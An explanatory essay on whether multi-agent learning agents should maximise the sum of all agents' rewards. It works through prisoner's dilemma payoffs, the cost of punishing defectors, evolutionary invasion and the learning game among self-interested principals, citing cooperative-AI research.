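# Summed reward as a goal for multi-agent learning, and whether self-interested principals would adopt it

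## What does it mean for agents to maximise the sum of their rewards?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. The designer has to decide what the reward measures. The obvious choice is to train each program on its own results. Training every program on the sum of all their results is almost as simple.

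Summed reward is a suitable goal for warehouse robots that all belong to one company. It is much harder to say whether it suits programs that work for rival companies, or for different people or governments, mostly for reasons of game theory rather than machine learning.

### Agents, policies and learning algorithms

In multi-agent learning, an agent is a program that acts in a shared environment and receives its own reward. At each step, it observes the state of the environment (such as the positions of robots and shelves) and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually by giving each available action a probability. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

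*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions and the main ways of improving a policy. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, and favours the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by estimating which small change in its parameters would raise the expected return fastest, and making that change.

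Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, define a learning algorithm as a rule that determines what a player plays next from what it has observed so far. Q-learning and policy gradients are examples. The learning algorithm determines how experience changes the agent's policy, which sets what the agent does now. Each agent has a principal, the person, firm or state that chooses the agent and gets its payoff. A principal may own one agent or a thousand.

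### Games and equilibria

The standard model for several agents acting at once is a stochastic game, or Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. Both the rewards and the next state can depend on every agent's actions, so an agent with a good policy may receive no reward because of what the others do.

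If all the agents receive the same reward, the game is purely cooperative. If the rewards always add up to zero, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' interests are neither identical nor strictly opposed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that would make room for another to cross its lane, provided the other car does not stay there. Both drivers can gain from this arrangement, but the second can spoil it by staying in the lane.

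The usual prediction is that players will reach a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only its own strategy. It need not be good for any of the players. An own-reward learner is an agent that maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) points out that if a group of own-reward learners settles on fixed, non-random strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

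### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game with a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues in early 1950 to play a game of this form one hundred times in succession; the story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists. The prisons are dispensable. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give it with these payoffs, the row player's first:

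| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so it is a strictly dominant strategy. The same is true for the column player, so both defect. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

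In the table, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and raises the other's payoff by 3, whatever the other player does. The switch raises the sum of their payoffs by 2, but each player would prefer to defect while the other cooperates.

In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, and a strategy can respond to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, which became famous by doing well in tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. With the payoffs above, permanent cooperation against grim trigger is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting at once brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more, so two fairly patient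 players can sustain it as an equilibrium.

Conitzer and Oesterheld warn against relying too much on repeated play to produce cooperation. Some games are played only once (their example is nuclear war). Repeated games also have many equilibria, including permanent mutual defection, so knowing that a cooperative equilibrium exists is not enough for a learner to reach it.

### Adding the rewards up

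Now keep the game and change what each agent maximises. In place of its own payoff, each agent receives the sum of both payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 4 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2 |

Each cell now has only one number because both agents receive the same reward. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives 6 and defecting gives 4. If the other agent defects, cooperating gives 4 and defecting gives 2. Cooperating is better by 2 in either case because the other agent gains 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperation has therefore replaced defection as the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation, which has the highest total.

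The general recipe is the same. Write rᵢ for agent i's reward function and Jᵢ for its expected return:

Jᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the list of everyone's actions, and the expectation runs over all the randomness in the policies and the environment. An own-reward learner with policy parameters θᵢ climbs the gradient of Jᵢ. To turn it into a summed-reward learner, replace rᵢ by r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ and leave the rest alone. With a step size η, the update becomes:

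θᵢ ← θᵢ + η · ∂(J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ)/∂θᵢ

Each agent still adjusts only its own parameters, but in whatever direction raises the sum of all agents' rewards. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) define their summed-reward variant this way in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They use the same training algorithm as for self-interested agents and change only the reward function.

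Suppose the row agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability p and the column agent with probability q. The row agent's expected payoff over the four outcomes is 1 − p + 3q. The derivative with respect to p is always −1, so an own-reward learner lowers p until it reaches zero. The agents' expected total payoff is 2 + 2p + 2q, whose derivative with respect to p is +2, so a summed-reward learner raises p until it reaches one. If both agents start with a cooperation probability of 1/2, each has an expected payoff of 2, which falls to 1 under own-reward learning and rises to 3 under summed-reward learning.

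An agent need not weight both rewards equally. Peysakhovich and Lerer study agents that put weight 1 − α on their own reward and α on their partner's, and call such agents prosocial. When α is one half, this objective is the sum of the two rewards, up to a constant factor. With the payoffs above, any α over one quarter makes cooperation dominant.

In economics, a welfare function is a rule that turns all the players' payoffs into a single number to be maximised. The sum is the utilitarian welfare function, but there are others, and principals might well disagree about which to use.

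Agents that maximise the sum of their rewards can still fail to reach the highest sum. In the Stag Hunt, another standard game, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both do it, and foraging, which is safe. Suppose hunting together gives each player a reward of 2, foraging gives 1 regardless of what the other does, and hunting alone gives 0. An own-reward learner should hunt only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to hunt. Adding the rewards helps by lowering that threshold to 25%. But if each agent expects the other to forage, both will still forage, even though their interests are now identical, because a lone hunter would reduce the total from 2 to 1.

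### Why designers reach for the sum

The main reason to maximise summed reward is that agents often do badly when each maximises only its own. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) cites six studies, from 1996 to 2009, as showing that two learning players in the prisoner's dilemma often end up defecting against each other. Piche and colleagues report the same tendency in language models. This happens even though the games are repeated and the agents could play tit-for-tat, probably because each agent treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. Defecting then appears to raise its own reward by 1 with no downside, so both agents defect, and neither accounts for how this affects what the other is learning.

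Agents that each maximise their own reward can do badly even when their interests conflict only slightly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and an agent gets a small bonus for choosing the lower level. If both choose 7, each gets a reward of 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10 and its partner gets 6. Each agent gains by undercutting the other in this way at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical algorithms that look only at the learner's own payoff, such as Q-learning and gradient ascent, would converge there. An agent maximising the summed reward would not make the first undercut, because it lowers the total from 18 to 16.

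Summed reward also has a technical attraction. When agents each maximise their own reward, every update by one agent changes how the others' rewards depend on their behaviour. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it undermines methods that assume a stable environment. Agents that maximise the summed reward still change one another's surroundings, but they share one objective. If they all update together, the result is ordinary gradient ascent on one function, with each agent adjusting its own share of the parameters. Progress is easy to define as an increase in the total. Du and colleagues note that a common reward even lets designers apply single-agent methods, by treating the whole team as one decision-maker.

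Rewarding agents for the sum creates what Du and colleagues call the credit-assignment problem. If one robot does something useful while another blunders, the robots can't tell from a shared reward which of them earned it. The sum is a better target than individual rewards, but it is a noisier signal and so harder to learn from. A good deal of research on cooperative learning is about coping with that noise.

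### One owner, many agents

When all the agents have the same owner, it is usually worth one agent losing some reward so that the others can gain more. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a common warehouse simulation in which robots carry shelves to a workstation. Each robot earns a reward of 1 for every requested shelf it delivers. While carrying a shelf, it has to stay in the corridors, where it may block other robots. The paper measures performance by adding up the returns of all the robots, because the task is collaborative. The company that owns the warehouse doesn't care which robot makes a delivery. A robot that reverses out of a corridor to let a loaded one pass loses a little time but helps its owner. If it were rewarded only for its own deliveries, it would learn not to do this.

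In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) train teams on a shared reward in this warehouse and two other environments. They caution that teams with nearly identical total returns can coordinate very differently, for instance in how often agents obstruct one another or pick the same task.

Wind farms are perhaps the clearest example. A turbine that faces straight into the wind produces the most power it can, but leaves slow, turbulent air for the turbines behind it. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that these wakes reduce the output of large offshore farms by between 10% and 20%. Like the gift in the prisoner's dilemma, turning a turbine slightly away from the wind lowers its own output but can benefit the others, because it can deflect the wake and may increase the farm's total output.

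WFCRL is a set of simulated wind farms for testing learning algorithms. Each turbine is an agent, and all the agents receive the same reward, which is the farm's total production divided by the number of turbines and adjusted for wind speed, minus a penalty for strain on the blades. Dividing by the number of turbines does not change which policy is best. Sharing a reward does not require central control. On a simple row of three turbines, agents that each ran their own copy of a standard algorithm did better than agents that shared a component for judging the state of the whole farm, though on a larger layout the agents with the shared component did better in two of three evaluations.

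The owner can also include other things in the objective, such as turbine wear, which costs the operator money too. *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent per turbine to maximise power while keeping fatigue no more than 10%, 20% or 30% above that of a baseline controller.

All this works because the sum is the owner's actual payoff. The rewards come in the same units and go into the same account, so a kilowatt lost at one turbine and gained at another leaves the owner's total unchanged. The owner also installs every learning algorithm. Shah and Marden observe that nearly all existing results on learning to maximise total utility require every player to follow the exact same algorithm. A single owner can arrange that unless a part is faulty.

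### A different principal for each agent

Without a common owner, neither of those supports remains. Dafoe and colleagues expect that machine agents will often act on behalf of particular humans, and argue that research on teams with a pure common interest should be complemented by work on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems. Training on the sum then means that a principal instructs its agent to value a stranger's dollar as much as the principal's own, though no one can make the stranger do the same. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) object to reward shaping on roughly this ground in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, calling it a strong assumption that agents can be forced to be prosocial.

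*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) raises the related complaint that the source of the additional reward is often unexplained in methods that add collective terms to an agent's reward. In the summed prisoner's dilemma, the additional reward has no source. The 6 that each agent receives for mutual cooperation is a training signal, and the two principals still receive 3 each.

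Using the sum can still be the right choice for a selfish principal. Peysakhovich and Lerer show that in Stag Hunts, a designer who controls only one agent and cares only about its payoff can do better by making it prosocial, because its willingness to hunt draws the other learner towards hunting too. But in Stag Hunts the best outcome is already an equilibrium, and both players want to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator's partner does best by defecting. If the partner defects, a summed-reward agent that still cooperates scores 4, but the other principal receives all of it.

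## Why can an agent that maximises the sum be exploited?

Others can exploit a summed-reward agent if it keeps cooperating while they defect. Whether it does depends on the payoffs. The definition of the prisoner's dilemma allows both cases, so it helps to write the payoffs as letters instead of numbers.

### When a summed-reward agent cooperates

A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff (Axelrod, 1984, *The Evolution of Cooperation*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Defection is then dominant, but both players get less if both defect than if both cooperate. In the running example, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

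A summed-reward agent compares totals instead. When its partner cooperates, the total is 2R if the agent also cooperates and T + S if it defects, so it cooperates if 2R > T + S. When its partner defects, the total is S + T if the agent cooperates and 2P if it also defects, so it cooperates if T + S > 2P. The payoffs in the running example satisfy both inequalities (6 > 4 and 4 > 2), which is why cooperation became dominant when the rewards were summed.

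Neither inequality follows from the ordering of the four payoffs. Axelrod adds 2R > T + S to the definition of the game so that players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. Exploitation depends on the other inequality, T + S > 2P, which is not part of the definition. It can be rearranged as T − P > P − S. The left side is what a defector gains when its partner switches from defecting to cooperating, and the right side is what the partner loses by switching. A summed-reward agent therefore lets a defector exploit it whenever the defector gains more than the agent loses. In the running example, the defector gains 3 and the agent loses 1.

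Commonly used payoffs satisfy both inequalities. Axelrod's standard example has T = 5 and the other three payoffs as above, so T + S is 5, which is between 2P = 2 and 2R = 6. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared learning algorithms with human players using T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and values of R between 31 and 50. T + S is then 62, which is above 2P and below 2R for every R in that range.

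People often think of cooperation as a gift that costs the giver c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. The running example is a game of this kind, with c = 1 and b = 3. In any such game, T + S equals R + P, so the total reward when only one player cooperates (T + S) lies between the totals when both defect (2P) and when both cooperate (2R). A summed-reward agent therefore cooperates however badly its partner behaves.

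### A prisoner's dilemma in which it defects

Now lower S from 0 to −3 and keep the other payoffs. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 4 > 3 > 1 > −3, but the totals are different:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 2 |

If its partner is going to defect, a summed-reward agent now does better to defect as well, because the total reward is 2 if both defect and 1 if only the partner does. Cooperating would give the partner 3 more but the agent 4 less. When both defect, the agent's principal gets 1, the same as an own-reward learner would have earned against that partner.

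An agent that maximises the sum cooperates with a defector only in games where the defector gains more from this than the agent loses. These include the usual examples and every game in which cooperating gives the other player more than the cooperator gives up, but not games where the other player's defection does the cooperator serious damage.

The agent can still be exploited in this harsher game, because it has to act before it sees what its partner does and so relies on an estimate. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the expected total is 1 + 5q when the agent cooperates and 2 − q when it defects, so cooperating gives the higher total once q exceeds one sixth. A partner that cooperates at random in one game out of five is above that threshold, so the agent cooperates every time. The partner then averages 3.8 a game and the agent averages −1.8. The agent would have averaged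 1.6 for its principal by defecting. The lower S makes the agent less willing to cooperate, but it also increases the loss each time the agent is exploited.

### What it costs to punish

Another possible defence in a repeated game is to defect later against a partner that has defected, as tit-for-tat and grim trigger do. If the partner is defecting anyway, an own-reward learner gains 1 in that round by punishing it, because defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.

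When a summed-reward agent punishes a defector by defecting instead of cooperating, it gains 1 and the defector loses 3, so the total for the round falls from 4 to 2. Punishment therefore serves the agent's objective only if it changes what its partner does later.

Punishing a permanent defector may well be worthwhile. Suppose that each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that nine more follow on average, and that one round of punishment has probability p of turning the defector into a permanent cooperator. Punishing lowers the total by 2 now. If it works, it raises the total from 4 to 6 in each later round. The expected gain is 18p, which exceeds the loss of 2 if p is greater than one ninth. An agent that maximised the sum and understood its partner would therefore need only a modest chance of reforming it to choose punishment.

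But its threats have a limit. Suppose a partner is certain to give in after k rounds of punishment. With the same 90% chance of continuation, punishing it raises the expected total only if 0.9 to the power k is greater than one half, which means k can be at most 6. A summed-reward agent that knows its partner will hold out for seven rounds should therefore leave it alone, which gives a self-interested partner a reason to be stubborn or to appear stubborn. Grim trigger is ruled out too, because permanent defection can't reform a partner once it has begun, and it halves the total in every round that follows.

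Economists noticed the same problem in people. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruism often makes people exploitable, and that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals.

*Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) models this with two players who repeatedly choose how much to give each other. Like Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents, each player puts weight α on the other's payoff, here between 0 (pure self-interest) and 1/2 (the sum). If either cheats, both permanently switch to the gifts they would make if they played only once. A higher α makes cheating less tempting, but it also makes those gifts more generous, which weakens the punishment.

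Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the giver's loss grows with the size of the gift. If the loss rises with the square of the gift, altruism always makes cooperation easier to sustain. If it rises with the fourth power, a little altruism makes cooperation harder to sustain. On Nakao's formulas, two purely selfish players can then sustain the best possible gifts if they value the next round at least 25% as much as the present one, but at α = 0.2 they have to value it about 37% as much. Cooperation can be hardest at an intermediate level of altruism. At α = 1/2 the difficulty disappears, because both players make the best gifts without any threat.

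Nakao also cites research on group lending, where borrowers are supposed to press one another to repay. A lending scheme that worked in rural Germany in the nineteenth century failed in Ireland, and one explanation is that the Irish borrowers were too close to one another to penalise defaulters. A study of Thai lending groups found a negative relation between altruism and repayment. These cases are suggestive, but close-knit groups of borrowers presumably differ from others in other ways too.

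Full altruism ends well in Nakao's model because both players are equally altruistic. A summed-reward agent that meets an own-reward learner is in a worse position, because its altruism makes it reluctant to punish a partner that has no altruistic reason not to cheat.

### Why standard training does not find the benefit of punishing

A sum-maximising agent with a good model of its partner would sometimes punish that partner, but an agent that learns by standard methods is much less likely to do so. Standard training estimates each policy update from a batch of games and treats the partner's policy in those games as fixed. Piche and colleagues note that developers train today's language-model agents this way.

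Suppose an agent has a single adjustable number, x. It cooperates by default, but when its partner defects, it defects in the next round with probability x. At x = 0 the agent always cooperates, and at x = 1 it plays tit-for-tat.

Training this agent on summed reward against a partner that always defects lowers x, because each punishment reduces that round's total from 4 to 2. If the partner always cooperates, the agent never has occasion to punish, so training leaves x unchanged.

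Now suppose the partner is an own-reward learner. It gains 1 immediately by defecting, but loses 3 in the next round if there is one (a 90% chance) and the agent punishes it (probability x). Its expected loss is therefore 2.7x, so it gains overall from defecting if x is below about 37%. An agent that punishes with probability one half would teach its partner to cooperate, and the total would rise to 6 a round.

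The benefit comes only after the partner has changed its policy, and the agent's estimate leaves that change out. While the partner is still defecting, the estimate includes only the loss, so x gradually falls. Once x is below 37%, the partner has no reason to stop defecting.

Standard training could find the benefit of punishment if the partner's existing policy already responded to it within a game, because the higher rewards would then appear in the same batch. But standard training doesn't account for how one agent's behaviour affects what the other learns between batches. Agents trained with opponent shaping, which does account for this effect, have learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

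The fixed-partner assumption alone does not explain why the agent can be exploited. Kasberger and colleagues trained Q-learning algorithms that make the same assumption and remember one to three rounds of play. Some of these own-reward learners arrived at tit-for-tat, although the algorithms cooperated only in games that have cooperative equilibria. Defecting against a defector raises an own-reward learner's reward, so it needs almost no other incentive to learn the punishing half of tit-for-tat. Training on summed reward instead pushes an agent to cooperate with a defector.

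### How defectors spread

So far the cost has fallen on the agent that cooperates unconditionally. It can also fall on everyone around it.

Imagine a large population of programs that meet in random pairs and play the running game for ten rounds on average. Programs that earn more become more common, because their owners keep them and other people copy them. There are three kinds. One always cooperates, one plays tit-for-tat and one always defects. The table gives the row program's expected earnings from a whole interaction:

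| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always-defect** | 40 | 13 | 10 |

Over ten rounds, a defector earns 4 a round against an unconditional cooperator, for a total of 40. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13.

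In a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat, a lone defector earns 13 while everyone else earns 30, so it dies out. If a few owners then switch to unconditional cooperation, they still earn 30, because as long as nobody defects, a program that would never punish behaves exactly like one that would. Selection therefore does not act on the difference, and the share of unconditional cooperators can drift up or down by chance.

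If that share is u, a rare defector now earns 40u + 13(1 − u) on average, or 13 + 27u. This exceeds 30 when u is greater than 17/27, about 63%. Above that point, defectors do better than everyone else and begin to spread. At the threshold, 37% of programs punish, which matches the single agent's 37% because a defector earns the same on average from this population as from one partner that punishes 37% of the time.

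The outcome depends on how many tit-for-tat players are left. Defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators, who earn nothing from them and become scarce. If only tit-for-tat players and defectors remain, tit-for-tat earns more as long as it makes up over one eighteenth of the population, and it can recover. If it has become rarer than that by then, the whole population ends up defecting, and each program earns 10 instead of 30.

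*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this route from cooperation to defection an indirect invasion. The defectors could not have invaded a population of tit-for-tat players until unconditional cooperators had drifted in.

The problem extends beyond tit-for-tat. Axelrod's tournaments and later analysis had made a strong case for reciprocity, and many readers took tit-for-tat to be stable once established. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it outperforms any mutant that appears in small enough numbers. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) argues that no strategy without randomness meets this standard. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) goes further and shows that if a game is likely enough to continue, and individual and collective interests conflict,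 every equilibrium can be invaded in two steps. First, a mutant that does exactly as well as the incumbents drifts into the population. Its presence then gives a second mutant an advantage.

This applies to bad equilibria too. In a population of defectors, a program that defects in the opening round and copies its partner afterwards earns as much as everyone else. If enough of these programs accumulate by drift, a program that cooperates for two rounds before copying its partner can do well. It loses the opening round against each of them, but both cooperate from then on.

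Simulations in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* support this. They use the payoffs from the running example and a 75% chance of another round. They start with 512 or 1,024 players that all defect, and small random changes can produce strategies of any complexity. Over many generations, the populations cycle between cooperation and defection. More elaborate strategies do not prevent this, since the general result applies to strategies of any complexity.

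*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if players always have some chance of choosing the wrong action, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of play. With the running payoffs and ten expected rounds, win-stay, lose-shift meets this condition. It cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, the two choices differ, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. The incumbents protect their population from defectors by exploiting unconditional cooperators in this way, because the unconditional cooperators then earn far less than the incumbents and can't drift in.

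Companies do not change their strategies at random, so the cycles do not predict how markets in software agents will behave. But the threshold calculation still applies. When most agents cannot punish defectors, an agent that defects earns more than the rest, and anyone tracking earnings can see this.

### Whether exploitation is bad for the total

One could object that if the aim is to maximise the sum, it shouldn't matter who receives it. In the running game, an unconditional cooperator earns 0 against a permanent defector, who earns 40. A tit-for-tat player earns 9 against the same defector, who earns 13, for a total of 22. By tolerating exploitation, the cooperator raises the total by 18.

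The arithmetic is right, provided that the defector would have defected anyway. The reply is a complete defence for a company that owns both agents, since the company collects the 40. It would also satisfy a public body that wanted to create as much value as possible and did not mind who received it. It does not help the principal whose agent was exploited, because that principal received 0 and would have received 9 with tit-for-tat or 10 by defecting throughout.

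A summed-reward agent always cooperates in this game, so whenever one side exploits the other, its principal is the one exploited and gets 0. The principal can't make up for this over many games by exploiting others in turn. If it exploited others as often as they exploited it, it would average 20 across those games, the mean of 40 and 0, which is better than the 10 that each side gets from mutual defection.

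Even someone who cares only about the total should hesitate to tolerate defection if the partner can respond to that tolerance. Two programs that cooperate throughout earn 60 between them, so if tolerance led the partner to defect, it reduced the total from 60 to 40. Suppose this person must choose in advance between an agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat, and that the partner will certainly defect against the first but may be deterred by the second. Tit-for-tat gives the higher expected total if the chance of deterrence is above 47%. Tolerance gives the higher total in a one-off meeting with a partner that will defect regardless, but probably the lower total with a partner that adapts to the agent it meets.

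Axelrod makes a broader version of this point. He argues that unconditional cooperation, which the Golden Rule seems to recommend because each player wants it from the other, gives the other player an incentive to exploit. It also hurts "innocent bystanders" who meet the successful exploiter later, since somebody else then has to reform the player whom the unconditional cooperator has spoiled. A community of reciprocators, by contrast, polices itself, because anyone who tries to exploit its members does badly. In the population above, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 from most partners and 9 from a defector, so each additional defector that the unconditional cooperators support also lowers the reciprocators' scores.

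Axelrod thinks punishment can be milder than strict tit-for-tat, which can lock two players into a long feud of retaliation. He suggests returning only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat. If that means punishing nine defections in ten, it is far more than deterrence requires here, since punishing anything above 37% of defections would make defection unprofitable. An agent could therefore ignore more than half of the defections it met without encouraging more. Standard training on the sum gives the agent no reason to stop there, because against a partner that is still defecting, each punishment it drops raises the total.

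## Would a self-interested principal choose such an algorithm?

When a defector exploits a summed-reward agent, the agent's principal bears the loss. Principals can deploy other kinds of agents, so how common summed-reward agents become will depend on what principals gain by choosing them.

### The principals' game

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, distinguish two games. The agents play the base game, which consists of the environment, the rewards and the available policies. The principals play the learning game, in which each submits a learning algorithm before the agents interact, without seeing what the others submit, and receives whatever its agent earns. Clifton and Riché measure these earnings as the average reward per step over an infinite run, so losses during a finite early learning period do not count.

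Write V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for what principal 1 earns when the two principals submit the algorithms σ₁ and σ₂. The pair is a learning equilibrium if

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂)

for every algorithm σ₁′ that principal 1 could have submitted instead, and the same holds for principal 2. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are learning algorithms.

Suppose each principal in the running prisoner's dilemma can choose either a summed-reward learner, which ends up always cooperating, or an own-reward learner, which ends up always defecting. The principals' long-run earnings per round are then:

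| | Other deploys summed-reward | Other deploys own-reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy summed-reward** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Deploy own-reward** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the original prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Each principal earns 1 more by deploying the own-reward learner, whatever the other does, so both deploy it and get 1 each. Summing the rewards removed the dilemma between the agents, but the principals now face it when they choose which learner to deploy.

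Researchers often test a learning algorithm against copies of itself, which covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. In self-play, the summed-reward learner scores 3 and the other learner scores 1. But a principal can't change what the other principal submits, so it has to compare the two cells in a column, and self-play covers only one of them. Good results in self-play therefore show that everyone would be better off if everyone adopted the algorithm, but not that anyone would adopt it.

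Clifton and Riché point out that reaching a Nash equilibrium of the base game is also not enough for a learning equilibrium. Two own-reward learners that settle on mutual defection have reached a Nash equilibrium. But if one principal switched to an agent that punishes half of all defections, the remaining own-reward learner should learn to cooperate, and both principals would earn about 3 instead of 1. The two own-reward learners are therefore not a learning equilibrium if such an agent is available.

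The range of available algorithms matters just as much for summed reward. In the harsher prisoner's dilemma, where S is −3, when a summed-reward learner plays an own-reward learner, both end up defecting and each principal gets 1. Two summed-reward learners that start out reasonably cooperative get 3 each. If these are the only two algorithms available, neither principal gains by switching, so both deploying summed reward is a learning equilibrium. The equilibrium disappears if the principals can also choose an algorithm that cooperates at random in one round out of five, because that algorithm averages 3.8 against a summed-reward learner, which is more than 3. A theorem from 2026 addresses whether any sum-maximising algorithm can avoid this problem.

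In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft, Clifton and Riché describe the aim as building agents that avoid conflict and that "rational principals prefer to deploy". A summed-reward learner meets the first condition, avoiding conflict, when it plays against other summed-reward learners.

### Ten principals instead of two

With more principals, each still has an incentive to defect, and it becomes harder to punish only the defector. Suppose ten agents each have one unit of money, which they can keep or contribute to a common fund. The fund triples every contribution and divides the result equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.3 to every agent. An agent that keeps its unit therefore gains 0.7, whatever the others do. Yet each agent ends up with 3 if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does.

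A summed-reward agent always contributes, because each contribution of 1 returns 3 to the group. Suppose k of the other nine principals have deployed summed-reward agents and the rest own-reward agents. The tenth principal gets 0.3(k + 1) by deploying a summed-reward agent and 1 + 0.3k by deploying an own-reward agent, so the own-reward agent earns 0.7 more for every value of k. Even if all nine others contribute, the tenth principal gets 3.7 by free-riding instead of 3.

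Some principals could still benefit from acting together. If four of them deploy summed-reward agents, each of the four gets 1.2, more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed. But the six who stay out get 2.2 each, and any of the four would get 1.9 by leaving, so a principal might reasonably wait for four others to deploy such agents first.

In the two-player game, an agent that withdraws its cooperation takes 3 from the defector. Here, an agent that stops contributing takes 0.3 each from the free-rider and the eight other players, who may all have contributed. A summed-reward agent has even less reason to do this than to punish a single partner, because most of the damage falls on players whose behavior it isn't trying to change.

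### Agents that want almost the same thing

Principals may still need agents that care about everyone equally, even if their own interests are already close. The two-part service that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, which economists call the Traveler's Dilemma, illustrates the risk of relying on close interests alone. Each agent chooses the quality of one part and receives q, the quality of the weaker part, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, 0 if it chose the higher, or 2 if they tie.

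No agent's reward is more than 4 away from q, so both want a good service and disagree only over the bonus. They still undercut each other until q is 0. Widening the range of quality levels doesn't help. With levels from 0 to 1,000, the bonus would be tiny compared with the value of a good service, but an agent would still gain 1 by going one level below its partner, and the only equilibrium would still be 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that widening the range can bring the agents' interests arbitrarily close to identical.

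They suggest two ways of reading the example. Each agent may be slightly out of line with what humanity wants, or each may perfectly serve a different part of humanity, with slightly different interests between the two parts. On the second reading, every agent does what it should for its principals, but all the principals still get terrible service.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) separate these two kinds of failure in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. A delegation game has one set of moves and two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for their principals. There is a control problem if an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences, and a cooperation problem if the agents fail to work well together. Sourbut and colleagues show that even when the control problem is completely solved, so that every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues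 them flawlessly, the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily far below the principals' best possible total payoff.

Summed reward addresses the cooperation problem by giving up some control, since each agent's preferences deliberately differ from its principal's. This can leave a principal worse off even if everyone adopts it. In one of Sourbut and colleagues' examples, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's reward by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two cars that maximise their own reward both take it and get 3 each. The total is highest if they take different roads, which gives one car 6 and the other 2. If the passengers value the routes as their cars do, the passenger sent to the beach road gets 2, when two selfish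 cars would have given them 3. Taking turns would fix this only over many journeys.

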